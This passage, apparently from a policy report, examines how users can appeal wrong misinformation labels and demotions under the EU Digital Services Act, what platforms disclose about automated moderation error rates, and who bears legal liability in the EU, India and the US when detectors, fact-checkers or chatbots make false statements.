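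Labels are harder to classify. A warning screen restricts a photograph's visibility because it hides the photograph until the reader clicks. A plain label under a post probably falls outside both articles, since everyone can still see the post. Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about demotion and warning screens in March 2026. When a rating brings both a label and a demotion, as Meta's False rating does, the post's author could indirectly dispute the label by challenging the demotion.

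The EU's voluntary code on disinformation partly fills this gap. Companies that sign up to its Commitment 24 promise to tell users when they label or demote their posts, and to let them appeal. TikTok and Meta report on this commitment, but neither gives appeal figures for labels or demotions. In the second half of 2025, TikTok made 298,007 videos in the EU ineligible for its main "For You" feed under its misinformation policy, more than the 218,163 it removed. Its list of actions that trigger a notification does not specifically mention exclusion from the feed, and its appeal figures cover only removed videos.

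A Community Note almost certainly falls outside the DSA's appeal rules, because users decide whether it appears and, on Meta's platforms, it does not reduce the post's reach. If a platform also cut the reach or advertising income of posts with notes, the author could challenge that cut, though not the note's wording. A chatbot's reply about a post doesn't restrict the post either.

### What platforms disclose about automation

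A statement of reasons should tell the pharmacist whether software made the decision, but platforms fill in this part very differently. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined all 630 million statements that eight large platforms sent to the EU's public database for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although Meta's own transparency reports describe extensive automated moderation.

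X's entries are the least useful. The researchers find it implausible that X made nearly all its decisions without automation, as it claimed, because it acted on the posts almost immediately. X also reported 20.9 million actions on its own initiative under its terms, but sent the database no statements about them. The database therefore can't show how often software alone decides a case, at least for Meta and X. It also can't show which posts were wrongly judged, because it holds details of each decision but not the post.

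These figures cover every kind of content, and misinformation is a very small part of it. TikTok says it removes posts automatically only when a violation is clear-cut, as with nudity, and sends less clear cases to moderators, who can check a database of fact-checked claims and ask fact-checkers about new ones. So the 91% can't be taken as the share of misinformation cases that TikTok decided using software alone.

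### Why the reversal rate isn't the error rate

Platforms often reverse moderation decisions when users appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users had appealed since the Digital Services Act (DSA) took effect. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard adds up the large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and finds that they fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. The rate ranged from 9.6% on YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA offers to a "self-graded error rate".

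People choose which decisions to appeal. Someone who knows that their post was accurate has more reason to appeal than a spammer does, so mistakes are probably more common among appealed decisions than among the rest. Many people with a good case also don't appeal.

| July to December 2025 | TikTok, EU | Facebook, European Economic Area |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for removal | Misinformation | Health misinformation, voter or census interference, or inauthentic behaviour |
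| Items removed | 218,163 | Over 3.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 62,111 (28.5%) | Over 3,000 (about 0.1%) |
| Removals reversed | 45,307 | 2,081 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 72.9% | At most 69% |
| Share of all removals reversed | 20.8% | About 0.06% |

TikTok and Facebook reversed similar shares of the appeals they received, but TikTok reversed about a fifth of all its removals and Facebook fewer than one in a thousand. If reviewers reverse every mistaken removal that someone appeals, and no others, the error rate across all removals is *ar* + (1 − *a*)*u*, where *a* is the share of removals that people appeal, *r* is the share of those appeals that succeed, and *u* is the share of unappealed removals that were mistakes.

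On TikTok, 71.5% of removals went unappealed. If all of those were correct, the overall error rate was about 21%. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it was about 73%. For Facebook, we can learn almost nothing about the error rate from appeals, because nearly all removals went unappealed. Many of them may have involved fake accounts, whose operators rarely complain.

Even TikTok's 21% is approximate. Some appeals may concern videos removed before July, and TikTok may have restored some videos because the evidence changed. Reviewers can also wrongly restore a false video. Still, the figure suggests that TikTok's system for removing misinformation, which combines software and people, makes a lot of mistakes. The rate was only slightly lower for videos removed under its policy on edited and AI-generated media. TikTok granted 87.6% of the appeals against those removals, reversing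 19.2% of all removals under the policy.

Averages across all content hide this. TikTok reported a precision of 97.6% for its automated moderation as a whole, according to Trujillo and colleagues. Separately, TikTok (2026) cites as evidence of accuracy that it restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed in the last quarter of 2025. These figures could both be accurate even if TikTok's record on misinformation were much worse, because it reported 259 million moderation actions on its own initiative in that half-year and removed fewer than one item as misinformation for every thousand of those actions.

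### What outside bodies add

Very few disputes go to an outside body. Maynard counts 14,989 that did in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms had decided. Of the 7,770 that outside bodies closed, 85.5% went against the platform.

Many of these wins probably involved no review of the content, so they don't necessarily show that the platforms judged badly. If a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe can find for the user by default. It did so in 72% of its 10,285 decisions in the year to March 2026. Where its staff saw the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. The pharmacist could therefore win her case without anyone reading her notice, and the platform could ignore the result.

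The centre has mostly heard misinformation cases from people who want posts taken down. Of the 322 misinformation decisions it made after seeing the content, 310 concerned posts that a platform had left up, and it sided with the user in 96 of them (31%). Only 12 concerned removals, and it agreed with the platform every time. This is surprising, because TikTok reversed most of the misinformation removals that users appealed. The platforms may have corrected their clearest mistakes before these 12 cases reached the centre. The sample is also very small. Even if platforms were wrong in a fifth of such cases, there would be about a 7% chance of the centre agreeing with them in all 12.

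Winning an appeal doesn't always change what the platform does. In one case, the centre found that an AI-altered news video about Russian missile attacks on Ukraine broke TikTok's rules, but the video was still online in mid-April 2026. In other cases platforms complied. For example, Meta restored a Czech photographer's picture about three months after the dispute began. The centre says it doesn't get consistent information on whether platforms carry out its decisions, so nobody can calculate how many users get their posts back.

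### The same removal outside the EU

Outside the EU, the pharmacist's rights depend on local law and the platform's own policy. In 2026, Full Fact appealed after TikTok removed a video in which one of the charity's fact-checkers explained how to avoid misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* says automated systems had flagged the video under a rule against violent and criminal behaviour. TikTok rejected the appeal without a meaningful explanation, and removed the penalty from the charity's account only after Full Fact completed a quiz on the guidelines.

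Full Fact then published a blog post about the case, and TikTok reinstated the video, citing a moderation error. Most pharmacists can't count on a blog post to get a video reinstated. Full Fact still didn't know whether a person had looked at the video during the appeal.

TikTok also publishes appeal results for other countries. Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA* reports that in one quarter TikTok removed 1,009,902 videos of all kinds in Lebanon and restored 23,953, or 2.4%, after appeals. Without the number of appeals, we can't tell whether this share is low because few users appealed or because few appeals succeeded.

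After using Meta's own appeal process, users anywhere in the world can ask the Oversight Board to review Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up. The Board's ruling on an individual post binds Meta, unlike the decisions of the EU's outside bodies. But the Board takes a very small share of the cases people send it, and favours those that raise wider questions. Its decision on the fabricated video of an attack on Israel came about nine months after the video circulated. A case about recall notices might improve Meta's rules for the following winter, but the pharmacist couldn't rely on it to get her notice restored in time.

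### Disputing a fact-checker's rating

If the notice stays up but carries a False rating, the pharmacist has to persuade the organisation that rated it to change the rating. Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* says that Meta doesn't change ratings itself. Under Instagram's terms as of May 2024, she could request one review, within seven days of the notification, and had to link to a source that supported her. Fact-checkers aimed to answer within three working days. If nobody had processed the request after 14 days, Meta rejected it automatically, so her request could fail because there were too few fact-checkers.

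A successful review removes the label, ends the demotion and cancels the strike against the user's account. If several organisations have rated the post, all of them have to change their ratings first. This protects against one careless reviewer, but one slow or stubborn organisation can keep the restrictions in place.

The pharmacist also shouldn't delete the notice, because deletion ends the review but leaves the strike, as Full Fact's *How we suggest people on Facebook and Instagram correct posts* also notes. In the French study, fact-checks more than doubled the rate of deletion, so some people with accurate posts may be losing their chance to appeal.

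Fact-checkers change a rating either because the author has corrected a false post or because the author has proved the rating wrong. StopFake, a Ukrainian organisation that rates posts for Meta, accepts both kinds of request, and its *Policy for Corrections* (2024) says that most come from people who have already corrected their posts. Someone whose post was accurate may still be tempted to rewrite it if that looks like the quickest way to get readers back.

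Appealing is hardest for her if the fact-check is right but Meta's software has wrongly matched her notice to it. Lead Stories' *Contact*, the appeals page of an American fact-checking organisation, tells users to look for the words "The same information was checked in another post", which mean that Facebook's software applied the label and only Facebook can remove it. Lead Stories also accepts appeals only from a post's original creator or publisher, so customers who shared the notice can't appeal to it.

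If the pharmacist thinks the organisation handled her complaint badly, she can report it to the International Fact-Checking Network for breaking the network's code. That puts pressure on the organisation to improve its procedures, but the network doesn't reassess her post.

### Notes and chatbot replies

An author can't remove a Community Note herself. X lets her request additional review, in which more contributors rate the note, but they may have no better evidence than the first group. Meta's notes also depend on contributors' ratings, and neither company assigns someone to call the ministry. She can post the recall page in a reply and hope that enough raters read it before X locks the note's status after two weeks.

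If a chatbot's reply is public, she can answer it with official evidence, as the Alt News journalist did, though this corrects one thread at most. She could also report the reply to the platform as unlawful content and appeal under Article 20 if the platform leaves it up, but a false statement about a post isn't necessarily unlawful.

The DSA does give her a way to reach a person. Hannes Snellman's *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces Article 12, which requires online services to give users a way to contact them that does not rely solely on automated tools. She could use this to report a fault that affects many replies, but it gives her no right to a reasoned decision. An AI company could easily do more by providing a form for people whose posts its chatbot has misjudged and assigning a person to correct the answer wherever it appears.

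### People who never posted anything

The customers who missed the recall notice may suffer more than the pharmacist, but they have no decision to appeal. The DSA gives complaint rights to people whose posts a platform restricts and to those who report a post, so a parent who reports the flu hoax can dispute a decision to leave it up. Parents who never saw the accurate notice, or who believed a wrong label on it, cannot use this process. Any claim for damages would be separate, and they would first have to discover the error.

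Platforms could reach many of these people without waiting for a complaint. When a fact-checker withdraws a rating, Meta could message everyone it had notified or warned about the post, including those who then decided not to share it. For a vaccine recall, the message should give the batch number and link to the ministry's page, because a parent who read only "we have updated a label" would not know what to do.

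### What an effective appeal needs

Platforms should notify the pharmacist of a demotion as reliably as of a removal, and the notice should name the claim that the detector matched to her post. She can't dispute a specific claim if the notice reads only "This post breaks our misinformation policy." If it reads "Our software matched this post to a claim that the ministry recalled every batch," she can point out the mistake in one sentence and knows whether to contact the platform or the fact-checker.

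Someone who did not make the original decision should review the appeal, and should read the poster's evidence before seeing the detector's score. The reviewer also needs the time and language skills to check a source, so a platform that decides most appeals in a few minutes should publish how many a person examined.

The deadline for deciding an appeal should depend on how soon the post will stop being useful. A platform can take a week over a disputed claim about medieval history. If an author supplies an official page that supports an urgent health notice, the platform should lift the restriction within hours and finish its review afterwards. This would sometimes restore a hoax backed by a convincing forged link, so reviewers should open the official website themselves before lifting the restriction.

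When the pharmacist wins her appeal, the platform should check every post that its software matched for the same reason and restore the accurate ones, whether or not their authors complained. It should also add her notice to the examples it uses to test the detector, so that the detector doesn't flag it again after the next update.

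## Who answers in law for a detector's mistakes?

An appeal can restore the pharmacist's recall notice, but it doesn't compensate her for lost customers or compensate a customer who used the faulty batch after a chatbot called the notice a hoax. Compensation requires somebody to be legally responsible. Up to five parties may have contributed to the mistake: the company that developed the AI model, the vendor that built a detector with it, the organisation that deployed the detector, the person who reviewed its output, and the user who believed or shared the result.

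When a platform's detector wrongly restricts a post, the platform is the obvious party to sue, since it set the threshold and restricted the post. But its terms of service usually allow it to demote posts, American law protects that choice, and EU law mostly regulates its procedures. A newsroom has the clearest responsibility, because it is legally responsible for what it publishes no matter which tool wrote the draft. At best it can try to recover its losses from the vendor, whose contract may well exclude them. With a chatbot, one company is often developer, vendor and deployer at once, which should make it simple to identify who is responsible, but a person harmed by a private answer may never see it. Reviewers rarely pay damages in any setting, because claims normally go to their employer. In many countries, a user who reposts a chatbot's false accusation can be liable for repeating it.

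### What platforms in the EU have to report

Most misinformation is legal in the EU, and the DSA doesn't oblige platforms to remove it. Platforms must, however, explain their moderation decisions, hear complaints and publish reports on their automated moderation. Under Article 15, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, these reports must include the tools' purposes, indicators of their accuracy and their possible rate of error. The largest platforms report twice a year, and all now use a common template, according to CADE's *First harmonised DSA transparency reports standardise platform content moderation data*.

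Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures from the first reports in this format, which cover the second half of 2025. Recall is another name for sensitivity.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding adverts) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

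Accuracy, the share of all posts that the tools judge correctly, is nearly useless here because most posts break no rule, so a tool that flags almost nothing still scores well. If YouTube's three figures describe the same sample, about 10,800 of every million posts broke its rules and its tools caught 16 of them, yet their accuracy was 98.9%. YouTube's recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that its tools caught, is so low that YouTube may have defined the term differently from other platforms.

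At Facebook's precision of 96%, one automated action in 25 was a mistake. If that error rate held for all 171.8 million actions Facebook reported taking on its own initiative under its terms in that half-year, about 6.9 million were wrong.

None of these figures covers misinformation alone. The DSA also doesn't specify which posts a platform should test its tools on or who decides the right answer, so a platform could choose easy cases or count a removal as correct because its own reviewer approved it.

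The largest platforms must also give the figures for each official EU language. Facebook and Instagram did so for all 24 languages and X for seven, while TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country. A figure for Belgium mixes Dutch, French and German posts, so readers can't tell from it whether a detector is much worse in one of those languages.

Appeals data can fill some of the gaps. When Meta's enforcement suddenly increased, DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* checked whether appeals and successful appeals had increased too. Such a rise would suggest a platform had begun restricting more acceptable posts, though appeals can't provide an overall error rate.

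### Risk assessments, audits and data for researchers

Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also identify and reduce systemic risks from their services, including risks to public health, elections and fundamental rights (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A detector can add to these risks as well as reduce them. It endangers health if it misses the flu hoax or demotes the pharmacist's notice, and the demotion also restricts her freedom of expression. A good risk assessment would therefore estimate both kinds of error.

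Platforms write these assessments themselves and pay for an independent audit each year. KPMG (2026) compared the audit reports and found steady improvement, though moderation and transparency reporting remained difficult. But a platform can comply with every procedure and still use a detector that relies on poor evidence. In *Governing Algorithmic Truth*, Shin argues that fact-checking systems embed assumptions about evidence and credibility, and that safeguards against technical harm aren't enough.

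Outside researchers could check those assumptions directly. Under Article 40 of the DSA, vetted researchers who study systemic risks can request data that isn't public, and the detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. A team could request a random sample of the health posts a platform demoted, along with the detector's scores, and have pharmacists and doctors review the posts. That would give a far better estimate of the detector's errors than any figure in the table.

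The Code of Conduct on Disinformation adds commitments to work with fact-checkers and support researchers. It was purely voluntary until July 2025, when it became part of the DSA's system. Auditors now check whether companies keep the commitments they signed, but companies can still choose which ones to sign. X left the earlier code in 2023, and Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube. A company that doesn't sign a commitment can't be in breach of it, but the Commission may consider an unexplained refusal when it judges how that company handles risks.

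### What the Commission has enforced so far

The Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. It imposed its first such fine, €120 million, on X on 5 December 2025. The decision covered paid blue checkmarks that deceived users, an inadequate database of adverts (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*), and obstacles to research on subjects such as disinformation (CADE, *Commission fines X €120 million for breaching transparency rules*). It did not concern a wrong verdict on a post, but outsiders can't measure how many verdicts are wrong without data.

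In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). The fine is still in dispute, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join the effort to overturn it. Fabbri's *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (2026) recounts that a committee of the US House of Representatives released the decision in January, before the Commission had published it. The Commission's secrecy makes it harder for other platforms to learn what it expects of them.

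Two recent steps against Meta deal more directly with the problems detectors cause. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made Meta's promises to improve reporting and complaints on Facebook and Instagram legally binding. Its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* gives Meta four months to carry them out. If Meta does, by next spring the pharmacist should find it easier to challenge a removal.

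On 3 December, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had neither properly assessed nor reduced the risk of scam adverts, some of which used AI to impersonate public figures. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments. The same reasoning could apply to a platform whose detector keeps missing the same health hoax. It would be harder to apply to a detector that keeps hiding accurate posts, because the public can see scam adverts but can't see accurate posts that a platform has demoted.

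Regulators may also turn to misinformation only after other harms. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), written for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, focuses on children's safety and addictive design. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) discusses the investigation into Grok, which X users had used to make sexualised images of real people, including children. She asks what regulators can achieve on more contested content if they can't enforce the law in this case. Her worry is reasonable, because a misinformation case would start with an argument about what is true.

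Individuals might instead sue a platform for breaking the DSA, though Peers notes that EU case law hasn't settled whether they can. At least one national court has allowed it. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court found that X had broken the DSA by failing to explain properly why it had restricted the account of a Dutch user, Danny Mekić. The court awarded him €1.87 in damages, an amount unlikely to deter platforms.

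### The EU's labels for AI-made content

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires people and companies to disclose that AI made something, whether or not the content is true. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can detect, and must make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Anyone who publishes a deepfake in a professional capacity must disclose it. The same applies to AI-generated text about matters of public interest, unless an editor has reviewed the text and takes responsibility for it.

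These duties began on 2 August 2026. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), providers of generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking output, a grace period that has just ended. The law firm Ropes & Gray puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and warns that national authorities may interpret the duties differently. Companies can sign a code of practice, which the Commission completed on 10 June, and rely on it to show that they comply.

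The marks should make synthetic-media detectors more useful, at least for content from companies that follow the rules. They wouldn't help with the flu hoax, because its photograph is genuine. The duties in Article 50 fall on those who make or publish AI content, so they don't require a platform to search for unmarked fakes. The DSA comes closer, because it lists labelling realistic deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms may need to take against systemic risks.

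The AI Act sets stricter requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit decisions, but its list of those uses doesn't include misinformation detectors. Even if it did, the requirements would come too late to help the pharmacist this winter, because Net Influencer reports that they now start on 2 December 2027.

### India makes platforms look for synthetic media

India puts more of the burden on platforms. Rules its government issued on 10 February 2026 require labels and records of origin for synthetic media, as Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* explains. The rules also expand platforms' duties to detect such content proactively. Large platforms must ask users whether a post is AI-made and use technical measures to check the answer, according to Chambers and Partners. Since 20 February, platforms have had three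 hours, instead of 36, to remove unlawful content after a takedown notice, Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content* (2026) reports.

Checking users' declarations means running a detector on an enormous number of genuine posts. Suppose users declare a million videos to be real, and 2% of them are AI-made. A detector that catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real videos would label 16,000 fakes and 49,000 real videos as AI-made, so about three-quarters of its labels would be wrong. These error rates are invented, and published detectors have done worse on fakes from recent generators.

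A platform that misses a deepfake risks liability, but it usually has much less to lose by wrongly removing a genuine video, so it has good reason to set a low threshold and remove anything doubtful. The three-hour deadline strengthens this incentive, since a reviewer may not reach a ministry or find the original recording in time. Justice Patel raised much the same objection to India's fact-check unit. The new rules do shorten the deadlines for handling users' complaints, which may limit the damage. A duty to publish error rates, like the DSA's, would help show how much genuine material platforms remove.

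### Why American law protects most moderation

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so an American pharmacist usually can't claim that Facebook violated her freedom of speech. Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of content that someone else provided, so Facebook isn't liable for the flu hoax. It also generally isn't liable for restricting, in good faith, material it considers objectionable, even if that material is accurate, like the pharmacist's notice. Section 230 gives much weaker protection for false statements that Facebook writes itself, such as on a label.

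In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws might cover. But the majority said that a platform's selection and arrangement of other people's posts according to its own standards is protected expression, and that a state can't interfere merely to create the balance of views it prefers. A law forcing Facebook to show the flu hoax without a label would probably fail a First Amendment challenge.

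Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a human being has made a protected choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a language model determines what counts as hateful. The Court didn't answer. A platform that uses software to extend a fact-checker's rating to copies of a post would have a better claim to protection than one that left the whole judgement to a model.

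*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) concerned federal officials who had pressed platforms to restrict posts about COVID-19 and elections. The US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the two states and five users who sued had no standing, because they hadn't shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had probably caused the restrictions and would probably cause more. The Court therefore didn't decide whether the officials' persuasion had become unlawful coercion. Detectors could make such pressure even harder to prove. If officials persuade a platform to lower its detector's threshold, thousands of posts may lose reach even though no official mentioned any of them.

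The federal government now applies pressure in the other direction. An executive order of 20 January 2025 accused the previous administration of censoring speech under the guise of fighting misinformation, and prohibited federal officials from unconstitutionally restricting speech. A month later the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into "tech censorship". In December 2025 the State Department told visa officers to check whether skilled workers applying for visas had worked in fact-checking or content moderation. Fact-checking remains legal, and *Moody* supports platforms that want to continue it. But if officials threatened a platform to make it stop labelling posts, that would raise the same constitutional problem as threatening it to make it remove posts.

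### When a fact-checker gets it wrong

A fact-checker who wrongly accuses someone of spreading falsehoods can be sued for defamation, which is a false statement that damages a person's reputation. In the United States, public figures must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Private individuals generally have to show only carelessness. A newsroom that publishes an AI-invented quotation without opening the source would have trouble denying that it was careless.

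Courts sometimes treat a fact-checker's rating as an opinion, which gives it more protection. In 2022 a federal court in California dismissed a claim by the journalist John Stossel over labels such as "missing context" on his climate videos, reasoning that calling an assessment a fact-check doesn't make it a statement of objective fact. In Germany, the Hamburg Regional Court rejected claims against Correctiv, which publishes both fact-checks and investigations, over its report on a meeting in Potsdam. The judges found that the disputed wording was protected opinion based on detailed quotations, according to Particle.news' *Hamburg Court Dismisses Suits Against Correctiv Over Potsdam Report*. Because this was an initial ruling and concerned an investigation, it offers fact-checkers only limited reassurance.

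This defence is weakest for the verdicts readers find most useful, which are those on questions of fact, such as whether the ministry recalled a vaccine. It is stronger for a verdict that a post lacks context, because that is partly a matter of judgement. But even such a verdict loses much of its protection if it relies on fake quotations.

Even a lawsuit that fails can exhaust a small organisation's budget. EU countries had until 7 May 2026 to introduce rules that let courts quickly dismiss clearly unfounded claims meant to silence public debate, though the EU's minimum rules apply only to cases with a cross-border element.

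A newsroom isn't responsible for every use of its work. If Meta's software wrongly matches the pharmacist's notice to a newsroom's correct fact-check of the flu hoax, any claim should be against Meta.

### When a chatbot makes a false statement about someone

German courts have begun to treat a chatbot's statements as those of the company that runs it. In August 2025, in the kind of public exchange where people ask Grok to check facts, Grok told an X user that the campaign group Campact got a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state funding. In an interim order of 23 September, Hamburg's regional court prohibited xAI, which ran Grok, from repeating the statement, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation (Landgericht Hamburg, 2025).

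xAI had to show that the statement was true but submitted nothing on the point. The court held that it made no difference that AI had written the reply, because xAI had adopted the statement by presenting it on Grok's account. As Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* explains, the judges also thought users would give Grok's answers extra weight because it described them as based on facts. A company that promotes its chatbot as a fact-checker may therefore find it harder to argue that nobody should have believed it.

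On 28 May 2026, a Munich court reached a similar conclusion about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. One summary had wrongly linked a publishing house to subscription scams. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German law normally makes a search engine liable for other people's content only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The court held Google directly liable because the summary made claims that appeared in none of the cited pages. DW reports that the court also rejected the argument that users could check the links themselves. Google said it would appeal.

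A Frankfurt court refused doctors an injunction over a mistake in a Google AI Overview because, read in context, the mistake wasn't serious enough. The court left open whether the summary counted as Google's own statement, according to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*. An appeals court in Hamm held a business responsible after its chatbot invented specialist titles for its managing directors. CMS reports that the business would have been responsible even if the chatbot had been programmed only with correct data. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may now consider the Hamm case. Its decision could matter to a newsroom or charity that puts another company's model on its website, since the newsroom or charity might be held responsible for the model's mistakes.

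The results are less clear in the United States. In 2025 the Georgia judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in a case brought by the radio host Mark Walters. One of her reasons, quoted by PPC Land, was that a statement isn't defamatory if the reader doesn't believe it is factual. This argument should be weaker when someone has asked a chatbot to check a claim, because they usually want to know what to believe.

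Google's AI falsely reported that Wolf River Electric, a solar company, had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales, and customers who believed it cancelled their contracts, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025). The company is seeking more than $100 million, and in January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to a state court in Minnesota, according to Quinn Emanuel. In July a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to pursue a claim that Google's Bard chatbot had falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later. The decision doesn't mean that Google is liable.

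Defamation law also does not cover many of a detector's worst mistakes, because the false statement has to be about somebody. A pharmacist may have a claim if a chatbot falsely tells customers that she invented a vaccine recall. Falsely telling them that the ministry has recalled no flu vaccine puts them in just as much danger, but it gives her no claim because the statement is not about her.

The DSA will soon cover part of this gap. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May. The company will have to assess risks to public health, which could include false answers about vaccines. But the designation doesn't give the pharmacist a right to have a particular answer reviewed.

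### Do data protection and product liability law help?

EU data protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. In March 2025 the campaign group noyb filed a complaint in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who ChatGPT had falsely said murdered two of his sons. In an earlier noyb complaint, about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI had said that it could block the information but not correct it. The pharmacist could use this right if a chatbot kept naming her as the source of a hoax. The right wouldn't cover a false answer that was only about the vaccine, because that isn't personal data.

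The EU's new product liability rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly include software. Someone harmed by a defective product won't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But the rules cover only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. They don't cover a damaged reputation or lost sales, so the pharmacist couldn't claim under them.

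If a customer falls ill after using the faulty batch, the rules cover the injury, but the customer may struggle to show that a defective product caused it. According to the preamble to the new law, information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view under the old rules in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court ruled that bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

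A chatbot company would compare its answer to that advice, while the customer would argue that the software behind the answer was defective. The customer's argument would be strongest if the tool had identifiably malfunctioned, for example by failing to load the ministry's page and then reporting that there was no recall. It would be weaker if the model had read the right page and misunderstood it. The Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew the proposal in 2025, so national law will have to deal with most of what remains.

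### Whose speech is an AI-written note?

Suppose an AI note writer proposes a Community Note under the pharmacist's notice, and the note wrongly says there was no recall. An independent developer runs the account, another company supplied the model, contributors rated the note helpful, and X displayed it. Under the Hamburg court's reasoning, the developer is the most likely to be liable for the note, because they presented it on an account they control. The raters are less likely to be liable, because they judged only whether the note was helpful and each had little influence on the result. It is less certain whether X also adopts a note by displaying it.

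In the United States, Section 230 probably protects X when an outside developer provides the note. It should protect X much less when the note comes from X's own Community Writer, so X may be taking on more legal risk as it writes more of the corrections itself.

Who is responsible for a note is a separate question from whether it has constitutional protection. ASIS International reports that the Munich court found AI Overviews had no free-speech protection because an algorithm produced them. If other European courts applied this reasoning to AI-written notes, governments could restrict an AI's correction more easily than the same words from a volunteer. In the United States, X could argue under *Moody* that choosing which notes to display is its own expression.

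But if displaying a note is X's own speech, an injured person can argue that Section 230, which covers other people's content, no longer applies. One federal appeals court accepted similar reasoning about TikTok's recommendations in 2024, while another ruled for Facebook in a case about its algorithm in 2025. Until the Supreme Court resolves the disagreement, X can't be sure that both the First Amendment and Section 230 protect it when it displays a note.

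### The duties in each setting

| Setting | Binding | Voluntary | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms in the EU | Report the accuracy and error rates of automated moderation; the largest must also assess risks, undergo audits and give researchers data | Commitments under the Code of Conduct on Disinformation | Separate error rates for misinformation, tested on a random sample that outsiders have checked |
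| Platforms in the United States | Very few duties specific to misinformation | Fact-checking, notes, appeals and published error rates | A general duty to measure or disclose wrong labels and demotions |
| Platforms in India | Label synthetic media, check users' declarations and remove unlawful content within three hours of a notice | Extra human review before labelling or removing genuine footage | A strong legal incentive to avoid wrongful removals |
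| Fact-checkers | Defamation law; in the EU, disclosure of AI-generated text unless an editor has reviewed it and takes responsibility | Professional codes, and records of which AI tool contributed to each article | Clear rules on how newsrooms and AI vendors share the cost of a mistake |
| Chatbots and other user tools | Defamation law; in the EU, data protection, AI disclosure and, for ChatGPT from January 2027, risk assessments | Source links, correction notices and independent tests | A remedy for false answers that harm people without naming them |
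| AI-written Community Notes | Defamation law, although it is unclear when X shares responsibility with the account's operator | X's entry test and rating rules | A publicly named person or company responsible for each AI writer |
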